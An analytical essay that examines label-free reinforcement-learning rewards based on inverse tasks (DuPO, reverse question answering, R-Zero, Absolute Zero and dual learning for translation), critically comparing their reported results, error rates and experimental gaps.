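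### The comparison with correct answers

To see how much DuPO loses by not having labels, She et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with a reward based on the correct answers. The two training curves stayed close, and both reached about 35% average accuracy after 600 steps. She et al. conclude that DuPO's reward is "accurate and effective".

The curves are better evidence for "effective" than for "accurate". In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B lost only 1.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. DuPO could therefore have a recovery rate not far above 0.5 and still train a model like this about as well as rewards based on known correct answers.

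Other label-free rewards have also matched rewards based on correct answers, including one that does not check answers at all. *SARL* (2026) describes a reward based only on the structure of a model's reasoning. Under GRPO, it improved average scores by 11.9% relative to the starting model, compared with 11.1% for correct answers and 10.2% for TTRL, which treats the majority answer as correct. *Dual Consensus* (2026), which uses a two-stage vote, also reports results on par with supervised GRPO. If a reward that ignores the answer can do as well as one that checks it, matching the curve for correct answers is weak evidence of how often a reward is right.

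She and her colleagues could have measured this directly, because they had correct answers for the training problems and used them as rewards in their comparison. Counting how many correct and wrong outputs passed the inverse task, at the start of training and later, would have given s and f.

They also trained the model on a human-annotated dataset from the DAPO project and again reached similar accuracy. They infer from this that filtering had little effect on the distribution of problems. But training on quite different problems can still produce the same average score. A better test would be to compare the difficulty of the problems the filters kept with the difficulty of those they dropped.

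DuPO's reward also takes more computation than comparing an answer with a stored one. A training step with 512 problems and 16 answers to each produces 8,192 answers. The model must then solve an inverse question for each answer, unless identical answers share an attempt.

### Choosing answers without training

A model can also use DuPO's inverse questions to choose among its own answers without any training, as in the earlier work on self-verification. The model writes several solutions, attempts the inverse questions eight times for each final answer, and keeps the solution with the highest success rate. Qwen3-4B's average on the two AIME contests rose from 68.4% to 77.7%, and R1-1.5B's rose from 20.0% to 38.7%.

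The baseline here is the model's ordinary score, not a majority vote over the same answers, which is the obvious alternative and needs no inverse questions. Jiang and colleagues compared the two methods on easier problems and found that selecting by recoveries alone beat voting by less than a point on average. Much of DuPO's gain might therefore come from sampling several answers instead of one. In the DuPO paper, She and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-4B with selection beat DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but those models had no selection step.

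Nearly all of the improvement came from AIME 2024, where Qwen3-4B went from 70.0% to 86.6%, or from 21 to 26 of the 30 problems. On AIME 2025, it went from 66.7% to 68.9%. A score of 68.9% isn't possible with 30 problems, but it fits 20 out of 29, and R1-1.5B's score of 24.1% fits 7 out of 29. One problem may have been left out, perhaps because the program could not write a suitable inverse question for it. If so, counting that problem as unsolved would give Qwen3-4B 20 out of 30, the same as its score without selection.

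### What the ablation leaves unexplained

She and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They removed the filters and trained two models on the entire dataset. The table gives averages over AMC23 and the two AIME contests, with the number of problems solved out of 100 in brackets.

| Training | R1-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
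| None | 35.8% (39) | 77.2% (79) |
| DuPO without filters | 39.5% (42) | 79.3% (81) |
| DuPO | 43.1% (46) | 84.7% (86) |

Without the filters, the averages were 3.6 and 5.4 points lower, a difference of four problems for one model and five for the other. If Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 is really 70.0%, as in the main table, its drop is 4.3 points instead of 5.4. Both models did worse, as one would expect from a noisier reward, so the filters probably help.

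The ablation does not show that the filters help by reducing competence asymmetry, because removing them brings back several kinds of question at once. Some have answers that do not determine the hidden number, some have answers that do but the model still cannot find it, and some let the model guess the number from the text, so wrong answers pass. The answerability filter cannot separate questions with missing information from those that are merely too hard, because the model fails both. She et al. also did not test the two filters separately, so it is unknown how much each one reduces false negatives and false positives.

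Training on the unfiltered dataset also changes which problems the model sees and how often it sees them. Questions the model cannot answer waste training steps even if they never lead to a reward for a mistake. With more steps, the model trained without filters might have partly caught up.

To isolate the effect of competence, a developer could start with inverse questions known to have a single solution, for instance because a much stronger model or an equation solver can find it. The developer would then train the same model twice on the same problems, once using its own inverse attempts and once using the stronger solver's. Missing information could not explain a difference between the two runs, but differences in f might contribute to it, so the developer would also need to count the wrong answers that pass.

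A more basic comparison is also missing. She and colleagues argue that recovering one part of the input works better than recovering all of it, but they report no mathematics experiment in which the model has to reconstruct the whole problem. The A + B example gives good reason to think that full reconstruction would fail for lack of information, but it doesn't show how much the model's weakness at the inverse task would add to the failure.

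### Limits and later work

In the preprint, She and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models of moderate size. The largest in their mathematics experiments has 8 billion parameters. In both versions, they also leave open-ended tasks for later. They suggest that for creative writing, the unknown part could be an instruction about theme, style or tone, which the model would have to recover from the finished text. But a story that states its theme in the first line would pass this check more reliably than one that leaves the reader to work it out, so training could favour worse writing. She and colleagues also name code and dialogue as suitable tasks, but test only mathematics and translation.

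*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic rewards, which come from the model itself, from external ones, such as running a program or checking a proof. Intrinsic rewards change as the model changes and are limited by what it already knows, whereas an external check remains equally reliable however capable the model becomes. This distinction helps in judging whether DuPO would work for longer training or larger models, because its reward has elements of both. The hidden number comes from the original text, so the model cannot change it. But the model does the inverse task itself, so both s and f can change during training. In mathematics, a developer could make more of the reward external by having the model translate the problem into equations and giving those to a solver, although the model could still misread the problem and produce the wrong equations.

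As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated DuPO's mathematics results. *SARL* and *Dual Consensus* compare their methods with other label-free rewards, such as TTRL, but the comparisons they highlight do not include DuPO. On their conference poster, She and colleagues point to a 2026 paper on translating long texts through self-supervised dual learning. A translation normally preserves most of its input, and that paper doesn't settle how well the hidden-number reward works in mathematics.

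## Answering questions and writing them

The inverse of answering a question is writing a question that has a given answer. DuPO uses the mathematical version of this pair as its main example of competence asymmetry, but does not measure the asymmetry. An earlier study did, and found that models were better at answering than at writing the question when the answers were numbers, as DuPO describes, but slightly better at writing the question when the answers were names or other text.

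As in the example of the box of red and blue balls, many questions have the same answer, so recovering the original question is a poor test of ability. A fair test counts a question as valid if its true answer is the given one. For 648, both "What is 12 times 54?" and "How many hours are there in 27 days?" are valid. The model then doesn't have to guess which question the developer had in mind, but somebody has to answer every new question to check it.

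Recovering the question makes more sense when the model works from a full solution. *CCQA* (2025) describes a way to choose among a small model's answers when none gets at least half the votes. A second model writes a question from each solution, and a program picks the solution whose question is most similar to the original. A written solution usually repeats the problem's quantities, so it narrows down the question far more than a bare "648" does. The method probably misses some arithmetic slips, since a solution with one wrong sum can still lead back to the original question.

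### Sixteen models in both directions

In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B, on 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. In one direction, the model answered the question. In the other, it received only the answer and had to write a one-sentence question that had no other possible answer and did not contain the answer. Neither prompt included worked examples or instructions to reason.

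| Type of answer | Pairs | Example | Stronger direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 900 | What is 26 times 4? (104) | Answering, by a wide margin |
| Number with text | 743 | When did Pope Hormisdas die? (523 AD) | Answering, by a wide margin |
| Well-known fact | 900 | Who painted *Starry Night*? (Vincent van Gogh) | Writing, slightly |
| Obscure fact | 900 | What is Paolo Uccello's final painting? (*The Hunt in the Forest*) | Writing, slightly |

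GPT-4o judged whether the given answer was correct for each new question, and it agreed with human judges 90% of the time. The automatic scoring of answers agreed with human judges 94% of the time. Graduate students also labelled 1,280 outputs in each direction, and their labels showed the same pattern.

For plain numbers, the gap exceeded 80 percentage points for Command-R and Llama-3. For textual answers, models were better at writing questions than answering them in 31 of 32 comparisons (16 models and two types of fact). Some of this small lead could have come from a slightly lenient judge, but answering clearly had no large lead over writing.

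For facts, writing questions was easier than answering them, probably because the model could choose which fact to use. A model has to know one particular fact to name Uccello's final painting, but it can write a question about *The Hunt in the Forest* using anything it knows about the painting, such as that it hangs in the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford.

Scoring models by whether they recovered the original question would have been useless when the answer was a plain number. Balepur and colleagues compared the models' questions with the originals, and none of the questions written for plain numbers matched, even when they were valid.

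### Why the numerical questions failed

When the answer was a number, the models failed largely because of the questions they chose to ask. "What is 487 plus 1?" is a valid question for 488, and any of the 16 models could presumably have written it. Balepur and colleagues examined samples from Llama-3 70B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and found that the valid questions mostly needed one arithmetic step or one fact, while the invalid ones often needed several steps. For 749, GPT-4 asked for the sum of the first 37 natural numbers, which is 703. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences is the cause, since raters tend to favour complex outputs, even wrong ones.

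Some models barely used the number. Claude 3 Haiku wrote "How many days are there in a year?" for 800, and Llama-3 70B produced 379 duplicate questions across the 900 plain numbers. When the numbers came with text, many of the questions had no definite answer. Nearly 60% of GPT-4's invalid questions of this type were unanswerable, such as one asking how many people attended "the annual community festival last year".

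The test also widened the gap. The questions about plain numbers needed only one arithmetic step, whereas the models wrote harder ones and had to do so without working anything out first. When GPT-4 could reason before writing, its accuracy rose by about 15 points but stayed well below its accuracy at answering. Having GPT-4 answer its own question afterwards did not close the gap either, which is unsurprising because the prompt did not tell it to replace a question that failed.

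As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models. The gap for numbers has probably shrunk, because reasoning models can try out a question before committing to it. GPT-4o, among the newest models in the test, was already much more consistent on numbers than the others. *Code2Math* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, reporting that human reviewers accepted 126 of 127 rewritten mathematics problems that GPT-5.2 had judged valid. A current model can therefore reliably filter out faulty problems, but the figure doesn't show how many it had to reject.

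### A question for 488

When asked for a question whose answer is 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" In a separate prompt, it correctly answered its own question with 77. No question of this form would have worked, because the first 17 primes add up to 440 and the first 18 to 501.

A consistency reward would compare 77 with 488 and give 0. That is the right reward if the developer is training the model to write questions, but it penalises a correct answer if the model is being trained to answer them. Suppose the model answers this question 16 times, 15 times with 77 and once with 488. Under GRPO, the wrong answer, 488, gets an advantage of +3.87 and each correct answer gets −0.26.

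The mismatch alone does not show which step went wrong. Balepur and colleagues could identify the faulty step because they judged the question and the answer separately.

| New question | Model's answer to it | Same as the given answer? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | Yes | Nothing |
| Invalid | Right | No | Writing |
| Valid | Wrong | No | Answering |
| Invalid | Wrong | No | Both |
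| Invalid | Wrong | Yes | Both, but the errors cancel |
| Valid | Right | No | The question has several right answers |

The first four rows covered 91% of cases. With numbers, the answering step seldom failed on its own. Usually either only the writing step failed, as with 488, or both steps did.

Models often answered their own invalid questions correctly, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 33% of cases. Balepur and colleagues conclude that gaps in knowledge cannot be the only cause of invalid questions. This is convincing for plain numbers, since there is always an arithmetic question with the given number as its answer, and GPT-4 evidently knew the sum of the first eight primes. It is less convincing for numbers with text. Given "127 countries", Claude 3 Opus asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and then correctly answered 188. It knew the facts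 behind its question, but it may not have known any fact whose answer is 127 countries.

### R-Zero: training on self-written problems

A model that writes problems can supply its own training data. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model: a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger isn't given a target answer, so it cannot miss one, but it can still write a problem that has no definite answer.

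The Solver answers each new problem ten times. If p is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2·|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The reward before the penalty is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do, and 0 if all ten do. The aim is to produce problems at the limit of the Solver's ability.

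The updated Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and a filter keeps those where three to seven of the Solver's answers agree. The most common answer to each problem becomes its label. GRPO trains the Solver with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and the next round begins. The Challenger's prompt also asks for a final answer, but the label comes only from the Solver's votes, and neither reward depends on the true answer.

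Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6% to about 49% on seven mathematics benchmarks over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. The labels became less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy twice, using different models to supply the true answers, and also tried a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Labels correct, GPT-4o as judge | Labels correct, Gemini as judge | One model in both roles |
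|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The two measurements differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain, but both fall steeply, partly because the problems became harder. The first-round Solver scored 59% on the first round's problems and 47% on the third's. When one model filled both roles, the labels were worse throughout and performance peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

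They also argue that wrong labels are not the main cause of the eventual decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 48.8% correct. They suggest that training only on self-written data makes a model's outputs less varied and amplifies its biases. But comparing the two models gives only weak evidence against wrong labels as the cause. Models differ in how much noise they tolerate, as the earlier experiments with Qwen and Llama showed, and a small model may tolerate less.

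### Faulty problems and wrong votes

A label can be wrong because the Solver made a mistake or because the problem has no correct answer, and R-Zero's rewards do not distinguish the two.

Suppose the Solver answers a valid but difficult problem ten times. Four answers are correct, five share the same mistake, and one is wrong in another way. Agreement is 0.5, so the Challenger gets the full reward minus any repetition penalty, the problem passes the filter, and the shared mistake becomes the label. In training, no correct answer passes (s = 0) and five of every six wrong ones do (f ≈ 0.83), so the reward favors wrong answers on this problem.

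Now suppose the Challenger writes a problem about the area of a triangle with two sides of 3 and 4, but omits the angle between them. Five of the Solver's answers are 6, based on a right angle, and the others are based on various other assumptions. The Challenger gets the same reward and the problem passes the same filter. A better Solver would not help, because no answer is correct. If the judge that measures label accuracy also uses a right angle, the label counts as correct.

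To measure how common faulty problems are, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, took 200 problems from each of five R-Zero rounds and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round problems that passed the filter, it was 27.6%. If those judgements are right, more than 70% of the labels on those problems could not be correct, however good the Solver was.

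This contradicts one of Huang and colleagues' reasons for the filter. They expected it to remove ambiguous problems, because these tend to produce scattered answers. It does remove the problems with the most scattered answers, but it also removes problems on which the Solver's answers mostly agree, and those are probably the most likely to be valid.

To test whether invalid problems hurt training, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a dataset of 1,273 problems. Both contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in one version, while in the other GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them, changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model scored 46.2% before training and ended at 46.5% with the invalid problems and 49.9% with the repaired ones. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model and may have improved the problems in other ways, but the experiment is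 good evidence that weak problem writing causes part of the decline.

The model also writes repetitive problems. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it groups similar problems using BLEU, which compares wording. This split the most common type into 22 groups, and smaller groups get a smaller penalty.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called R-Quest. Before the rounds begin, they train the Solver to return "INVALID" for faulty problems, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. If more than half of the Solver's responses to a new problem are "INVALID", the writer gets a negative reward. The untrained model also compares pairs of problems to detect repeated types. After ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 5.8 points above its starting score with R-Quest and 11.6 points below it with R-Zero. Unlike R-Zero,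 R-Quest depends on a stronger model's labels at the start.

### Absolute Zero: labels from running a program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids votes by restricting the problems to short Python programs. The same model writes and solves the problems. To write one, it proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. To solve one, it sees two of these three parts and supplies the third. When the missing part is the program, it instead sees several input-output pairs and a description.

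Python also checks the proposals. A program has to run without errors, avoid unsafe packages and give the same output twice. If it passes, its label is correct by construction, however hard the problems become. A label error like those in R-Zero could come only from a rare fault in the check, such as passing a random program that happens to give the same output both times.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct result. When it has to find an input from a program and its output, any input that produces that output counts, even if it isn't the original one. For example, if the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct. This is the validity test again, with an exact check instead of a judge.

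The writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver almost never solves. A success rate of one in ten gives a reward of 0.9, while one in two gives 0.5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say this formula favours problems of moderate difficulty.

Absolute Zero raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it trained the model only on programs. But exact labels do not guarantee the best results. When Huang and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored 46.4% on mathematics and R-Zero scored 49.9%. R-Zero's labels were much less accurate, but its problems were closer to those in the tests.

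A problem can also have a correct label and not be worth solving. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) criticises methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, that reward the writer based only on how often the solver succeeds. Over time, the writer learns to produce artificially complex problems that teach the solver little. *Reverse Question Answering* found a similar tendency in models that had no such reward, which suggests the preference for complexity may be present from the start.

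Other researchers have looked for a more reliable check in subjects where a program cannot simply compute the answer. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking that a problem is valid before treating the solver's failure as a sign that it is hard. The evidence is clearest for integration, where an exact check is possible. In general mathematics, the check is noisier because a language model has to judge validity. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge as a third role, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the problem writer a few human examples to work from. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found that collapse is the default unless developers both control what enters the training data and tie the reward to something outside the model. R-Zero's filter is an attempt to control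 the training data, but its reward is not tied to anything outside the model.

### Starting from a known answer

*Search Self-play* (2025) uses the training method closest to reverse question answering. It trains models to answer questions by searching for documents. The problem writer receives a known answer, searches for information about it, and writes a question. To check the question, the solver first tries to answer it using the writer's search results. If it reaches the known answer, the question is probably valid, and the solver then has to answer it with its own searches.

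This arrangement separates the two kinds of error better than a vote does. If the solver fails with the documents at hand, the problem is probably the question, and if it fails only without them, the problem is probably its searching. The solver may still misread the documents and reject a valid question. That loses a training example but does not add a wrong label to the data, because the answer was known before the question was written. The hidden number gives DuPO a similar guarantee.

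## Translation and back-translation

Translation was the first task in which researchers used the inverse as a training reward, and it suits this method better than mathematics or factual recall. A good translation preserves most of the information in the input, and the model has the translation in its prompt when it works backwards. But a sentence has many correct translations, and models often translate much better in one direction than in the other.

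### Two translators that grade each other

In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) train an English-to-French translator and a French-to-English translator together. For each English sentence, the method takes five steps:

1. The English-to-French translator writes two French candidates.
2. A language model trained only on French text scores each candidate for fluency.
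3. The French-to-English translator reads each candidate. The reconstruction score is the log-probability it gives to the original English sentence.
4. The reward is w times the fluency score plus (1 − w) times the reconstruction score, with w set to 0.005.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the English-to-French translator with this reward. Ordinary training makes the French-to-English translator more likely to return the original sentence from each candidate.

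The translators then exchange roles and start from a French sentence.

The reconstruction score is less sensitive to the choice between synonyms than a comparison of texts is. Suppose the French-to-English translator gives "fast" a probability of 0.6 and "quick" a probability of 0.3. When writing a back-translation, it would usually choose "fast" and lose BLEU points, as in the fox example. With log-probabilities, the original word "quick" lowers the score of every candidate that uses the same French adjective by roughly 1.2, so it hardly affects which candidate scores higher.

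Step 5 also trains the inverse task, so a weak inverse translator can improve. Both translators still need some initial competence, because a translator that cannot translate French gives no useful score to any candidate. Xia and colleagues first trained them on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, or on a tenth of those pairs. They then mixed such pairs into dual learning and gradually phased them out. They hoped that later versions could start from nothing. One reviewer doubted this in the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, because earlier work on reinforcement learning for translation had found the feedback too weak without a trained starting model.

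The table gives BLEU scores before and after dual learning. The last column compares English sentences with their own round trips.

| Sentence pairs | Stage | English to French | French to English | Round trip from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Before | 29.92 | 27.49 | 39.92 |
| 12 million | After | 32.06 | 29.78 | 51.84 |
| 1.2 million | Before | 25.32 | 22.27 | 28.28 |
| 1.2 million | After | 28.73 | 27.50 | 48.94 |

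Translation improved in both directions, but the round trips improved far more. The translators trained with dual learning and 1.2 million sentence pairs were no better in either direction than ordinary translators trained on 12 million, yet their round trips scored 9 points higher. Each translator had probably learned to choose wording that its partner would turn back into the original. A high round-trip score is therefore poor evidence of good translation once a model has trained on round trips.

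One of Xia and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. Before dual learning, the model translated "the majority of the growth" into natural French as "la plus grande partie de la croissance", and the back-translation was "most of the growth". Afterwards, the model wrote "la majorité de la croissance", and the back-translation was "the majority of growth". The new French is also acceptable, but it is closer to the English word for word. In their other example, training removed a mistakenly repeated "two" but also lost "therefore". Two examples are too few to show how common either kind of change was.

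A single model can also translate in both directions. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) describes a multilingual model that does this and learns from the same two kinds of reward. DuPO also uses one model for both directions, so that model's strengths and weaknesses affect both the translation and its grade.

### Models read small languages better than they write them

*Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) compared the quality of translation into and out of Romansh, a Swiss minority language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over the six varieties.

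| Model | German to Romansh | Romansh to German |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| Apertus (70B) | 13.7 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 51.2 |

BLEU scores for different target languages are not strictly comparable, since a translation can differ from the reference in more ways when the language has more word forms or less settled spelling. But this cannot explain most of the gap, because much higher scores into Romansh are possible. Vamvas and colleagues trained a much smaller model that averaged 42.6 from German to Romansh on a test where Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 24.6.

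Other small languages show the same pattern. For Kokborok, a language of northeast India, *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports BLEU scores of 38.56 into English and 15.25 from English with the same system. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) tested translation between English and about 1,600 languages and found that existing models could often interpret a poorly supported language but frequently failed to write anything close to it.

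Vamvas and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Knowledge of related languages may help a model understand a small language more than it helps the model write one. Small languages may also vary more in their written form, which would make it harder for a model to produce the right one. And models tend to split words in these languages into more tokens, which leaves more chances for an error. For Romansh, they suspect that variation matters most. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate into Sutsilvan, the variety with the fewest speakers, its output scored 10.0 against Sutsilvan references and 27.2 against references in Rumantsch Grischun, a constructed standard that the government uses. On a separate half of the test, newer models still scored low for Sutsilvan, with 17.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 14.8 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

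The effect of this asymmetry on a reconstruction reward depends on which language the round trip starts in. If a developer starts from German, the model does the harder task first, and the developer uses the easier task to grade the result. If the developer starts from Sutsilvan, the model may translate into German well, but it then has to translate back into Sutsilvan. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a BLEU score of about 10 when it translated correct, human-written German into Sutsilvan, so even a perfect German translation would get a round-trip score of about 10. This is the form of competence asymmetry that DuPO describes. If the aim is to improve translation into the language that the model writes worse, a developer can avoid the problem, with no drawback, by starting the round trip from the other language.

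### When dual learning should help

Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2020) worked out a condition for dual learning to improve a translator in *Dual Learning*. They treat all sentences with the same meaning as equivalent, so a paraphrase counts as a successful return. Their calculation starts from three quantities:

- p is the share of sentences that the forward translator gets right.
- q is the share of the forward translator's outputs that the inverse translator gets right, whether or not those outputs were correct translations.
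- δ is the chance that the original meaning returns when both translators make a mistake.

Suppose that p is 0.8, q is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, and that the two translators' errors are independent. The results for 100 sentences are as follows.

| Forward translation | Inverse translation | Sentences | Original meaning returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 0 |
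| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 1 |

The round trip fails for 59 sentences, 40 of which were translated correctly. Dual learning tries to make failed round trips succeed. Zhao and colleagues divide the sentences with failed round trips into three shares according to what happens after training. In share α the translation is correct and the round trip succeeds, in share β the translation is wrong but the round trip succeeds anyway, and in share γ the round trip still fails. They describe α as the chance of correcting a wrong translation, but it also includes sentences like the 40 above, where the forward translation was already correct and only the inverse had to improve.

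Their formula for accuracy after training, with independent errors, is

pq + α · [1 − pq − δ(1 − p)(1 − q)]

The part in square brackets is the share of failed round trips, 0.59 in the example. Zhao and colleagues then assume that γ is 0 and that α and β have the same ratio as the correct and wrong translations that returned before training, which is 40 to 1 here. Under these assumptions, dual learning improves the forward translator whenever

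q > δ / (1 + δ)

If δ is 0.1, the inverse translator needs to be right only about 9% of the time. In the example, α would be about 0.976, and accuracy would rise from 80% to 97.6%.

Zhao and colleagues call this condition very mild, but that assumes training repairs every failed round trip, including those that failed because of the inverse translator. Their own measurements do not support this. For English to German, they counted a translation as right if its BLEU score against the reference was above 10, and found α = 0.30, β = 0.28 and γ = 0.42. With those values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 58% in the example, below the starting 80%.

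The formula counts only correct translations that also pass the round trip, so that fall does not predict a fall in true accuracy. About 25 of the 100 sentences still fail the round trip, and their translations may be correct. True accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 58% to about 82%, and the formula cannot show whether training helped. In the actual experiment, training slightly improved the translations, raising the share above the threshold from 65% to 70%.

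The high β is more worrying. Almost half the sentences that began to return after training had translations that counted as wrong. Some of those translations were probably good, since a BLEU threshold can reject valid paraphrases of the single reference, just as it can when used in a reward. Even so, the assumed ratio of 40 to 1 looks far too optimistic.

### Training the backward step

Attia and Fikri (2026) combine round trips with GRPO in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. They use the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB, a family of translation models that covers about 200 languages. The model translates an English sentence into another language four times, then translates each result back into English four times. The reward compares each back-translation with the original English.

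As Attia and Fikri describe the method, GRPO then trains the model on the backward step, whereas DuPO rewards the forward translation. The original English serves as a correct answer for the back-translation, so a bad back-translation gets a low reward without penalising the forward translation. The forward direction can still improve because one model does both tasks. However, the model may learn to recover good English from a poor translation, which would make the round trip succeed without improving the translation.

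They mainly use chrF++ for the reward, which compares short sequences of characters as well as words. It gives partial credit when two words share a stem but have different endings. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English, measured against human references.

| Language | 600M, before | 600M, after | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 26.01 | 28.73 |
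| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 24.73 | 26.66 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 18.24 | 22.97 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 49.41 | 50.76 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 44.31 | 44.77 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 50.10 | 55.16 |

The averages rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 2.7 for the larger one. The "before" averages that Attia and Fikri print are higher than the averages of their own rows, which makes the gains look smaller. The scores are based on human references rather than on the round trip, so they are good evidence that the translations improved.

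Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, gained the least. After training, a separate language model rated the Bhojpuri translations slightly less natural than before, and those in the other five languages more natural. The back-translations from Bhojpuri also moved slightly further in meaning from the original English. Attia and Fikri suggest that Bhojpuri's variety of word forms may be responsible, but they do not test this.

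Training with BLEU as the reward raised chrF++ scores by an average of 1.60 points over six combinations of model and language, compared with 2.47 for chrF++ alone and 2.41 for the two together. This comparison somewhat favours chrF++, because chrF++ was also the test measure.

### DuPO's translation results

She et al. used DuPO to train Seed-X-7B-Instruct, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter translation model. They used 1,000 training prompts for each of 28 languages and tested all 756 translation directions between those languages, with 50 sentences per direction. COMET and BLEURT in the table are neural models that estimate how a human would rate a translation.

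| Model | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-X-7B-Instruct | 28.8 | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Seed-X-7B-Instruct with DuPO | 30.3 | 89.1 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.2 | 89.2 | 75.0 |

All three measures improved, and the 7-billion-parameter model caught up with a far larger one. If training had only brought the wording closer to the references, the COMET and BLEURT scores would probably have changed less.

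DuPO's remedy for competence asymmetry is to have the model recover only part of the input, but this experiment does not test that remedy. In She and colleagues' worked translation example, the inverse task is ordinary back-translation of the whole sentence, as in dual learning. The gains suggest that round trips work for a model that already translates well in both directions, but they do not show that recovering only part of the input would help a model that doesn't.

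It is also unclear whether the training used human translations. She and her colleagues collected 7,000 pairs of translated sentences from the development part of Flores, a translation benchmark, "to support our experiments", but did not explain what the pairs were for. The test sentences came from another part of Flores. The pairs could account for some of the gain if they were training data, and for less of it if they were used only to choose settings or monitor progress.

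Human experts also rated translations from English and Chinese into seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained model averaged about 3.67, roughly level with GPT-4o and well above Google Translate. The published chart has no score for Seed-X-7B-Instruct before training, so these ratings do not measure how much DuPO contributed.

### The Greek-roots sentence, phrase by phrase

She and colleagues chose the sentence about the West and its Greek roots to show that the reward can distinguish a good translation from a poor one. The back-translations of its two Chinese translations had BLEU scores of 82.07 and 16.11. The table compares phrases from the original with the low-scoring back-translation.

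| Original | Low-scoring back-translation | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| knowledge of Greek | understanding of the Greek language | Almost none |
| declined | gradually fades | Different tense, slightly stronger |
| the West found itself cut off | the West finds itself cut off | Different tense |
| its Greek philosophical and scientific roots | the roots of Greek philosophy and science | The roots no longer clearly belong to the West |

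The Chinese translations explain little of the 66-point gap. The high-scoring one is no closer to the original English, but the inverse task happened to restore the original wording from it. For "cut off", the low-scoring translation has a verb that means "isolated" or "cut off", while in the high-scoring one the West "lost contact" with its roots. The inverse task turned "lost contact" back into "cut off". Neither Chinese sentence has a word for "its" before "roots", but "its" reappeared only in the high-scoring back-translation.

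The low-scoring translation has a small fault: its Chinese verb means "disappear", which is stronger than "decline", so a careful judge might prefer the other translation. Its lower score against the human reference adds little evidence of a fault, because the reference itself mistranslates "knowledge of Greek" as "Greek knowledge". Both candidates make clear that Greek is the language, but the high-scoring one shares more words with the reference in that clause. The reward mostly penalised different wording.

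### Measuring the distance in meaning

Scoring by meaning would bring the two back-translations' rewards closer together, but a smaller gap does not necessarily help under GRPO. In a group of only two outputs, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 66 points or by 1. The measure has to score good paraphrases almost as high as back-translations that reproduce the source exactly, and score wrong translations lower.

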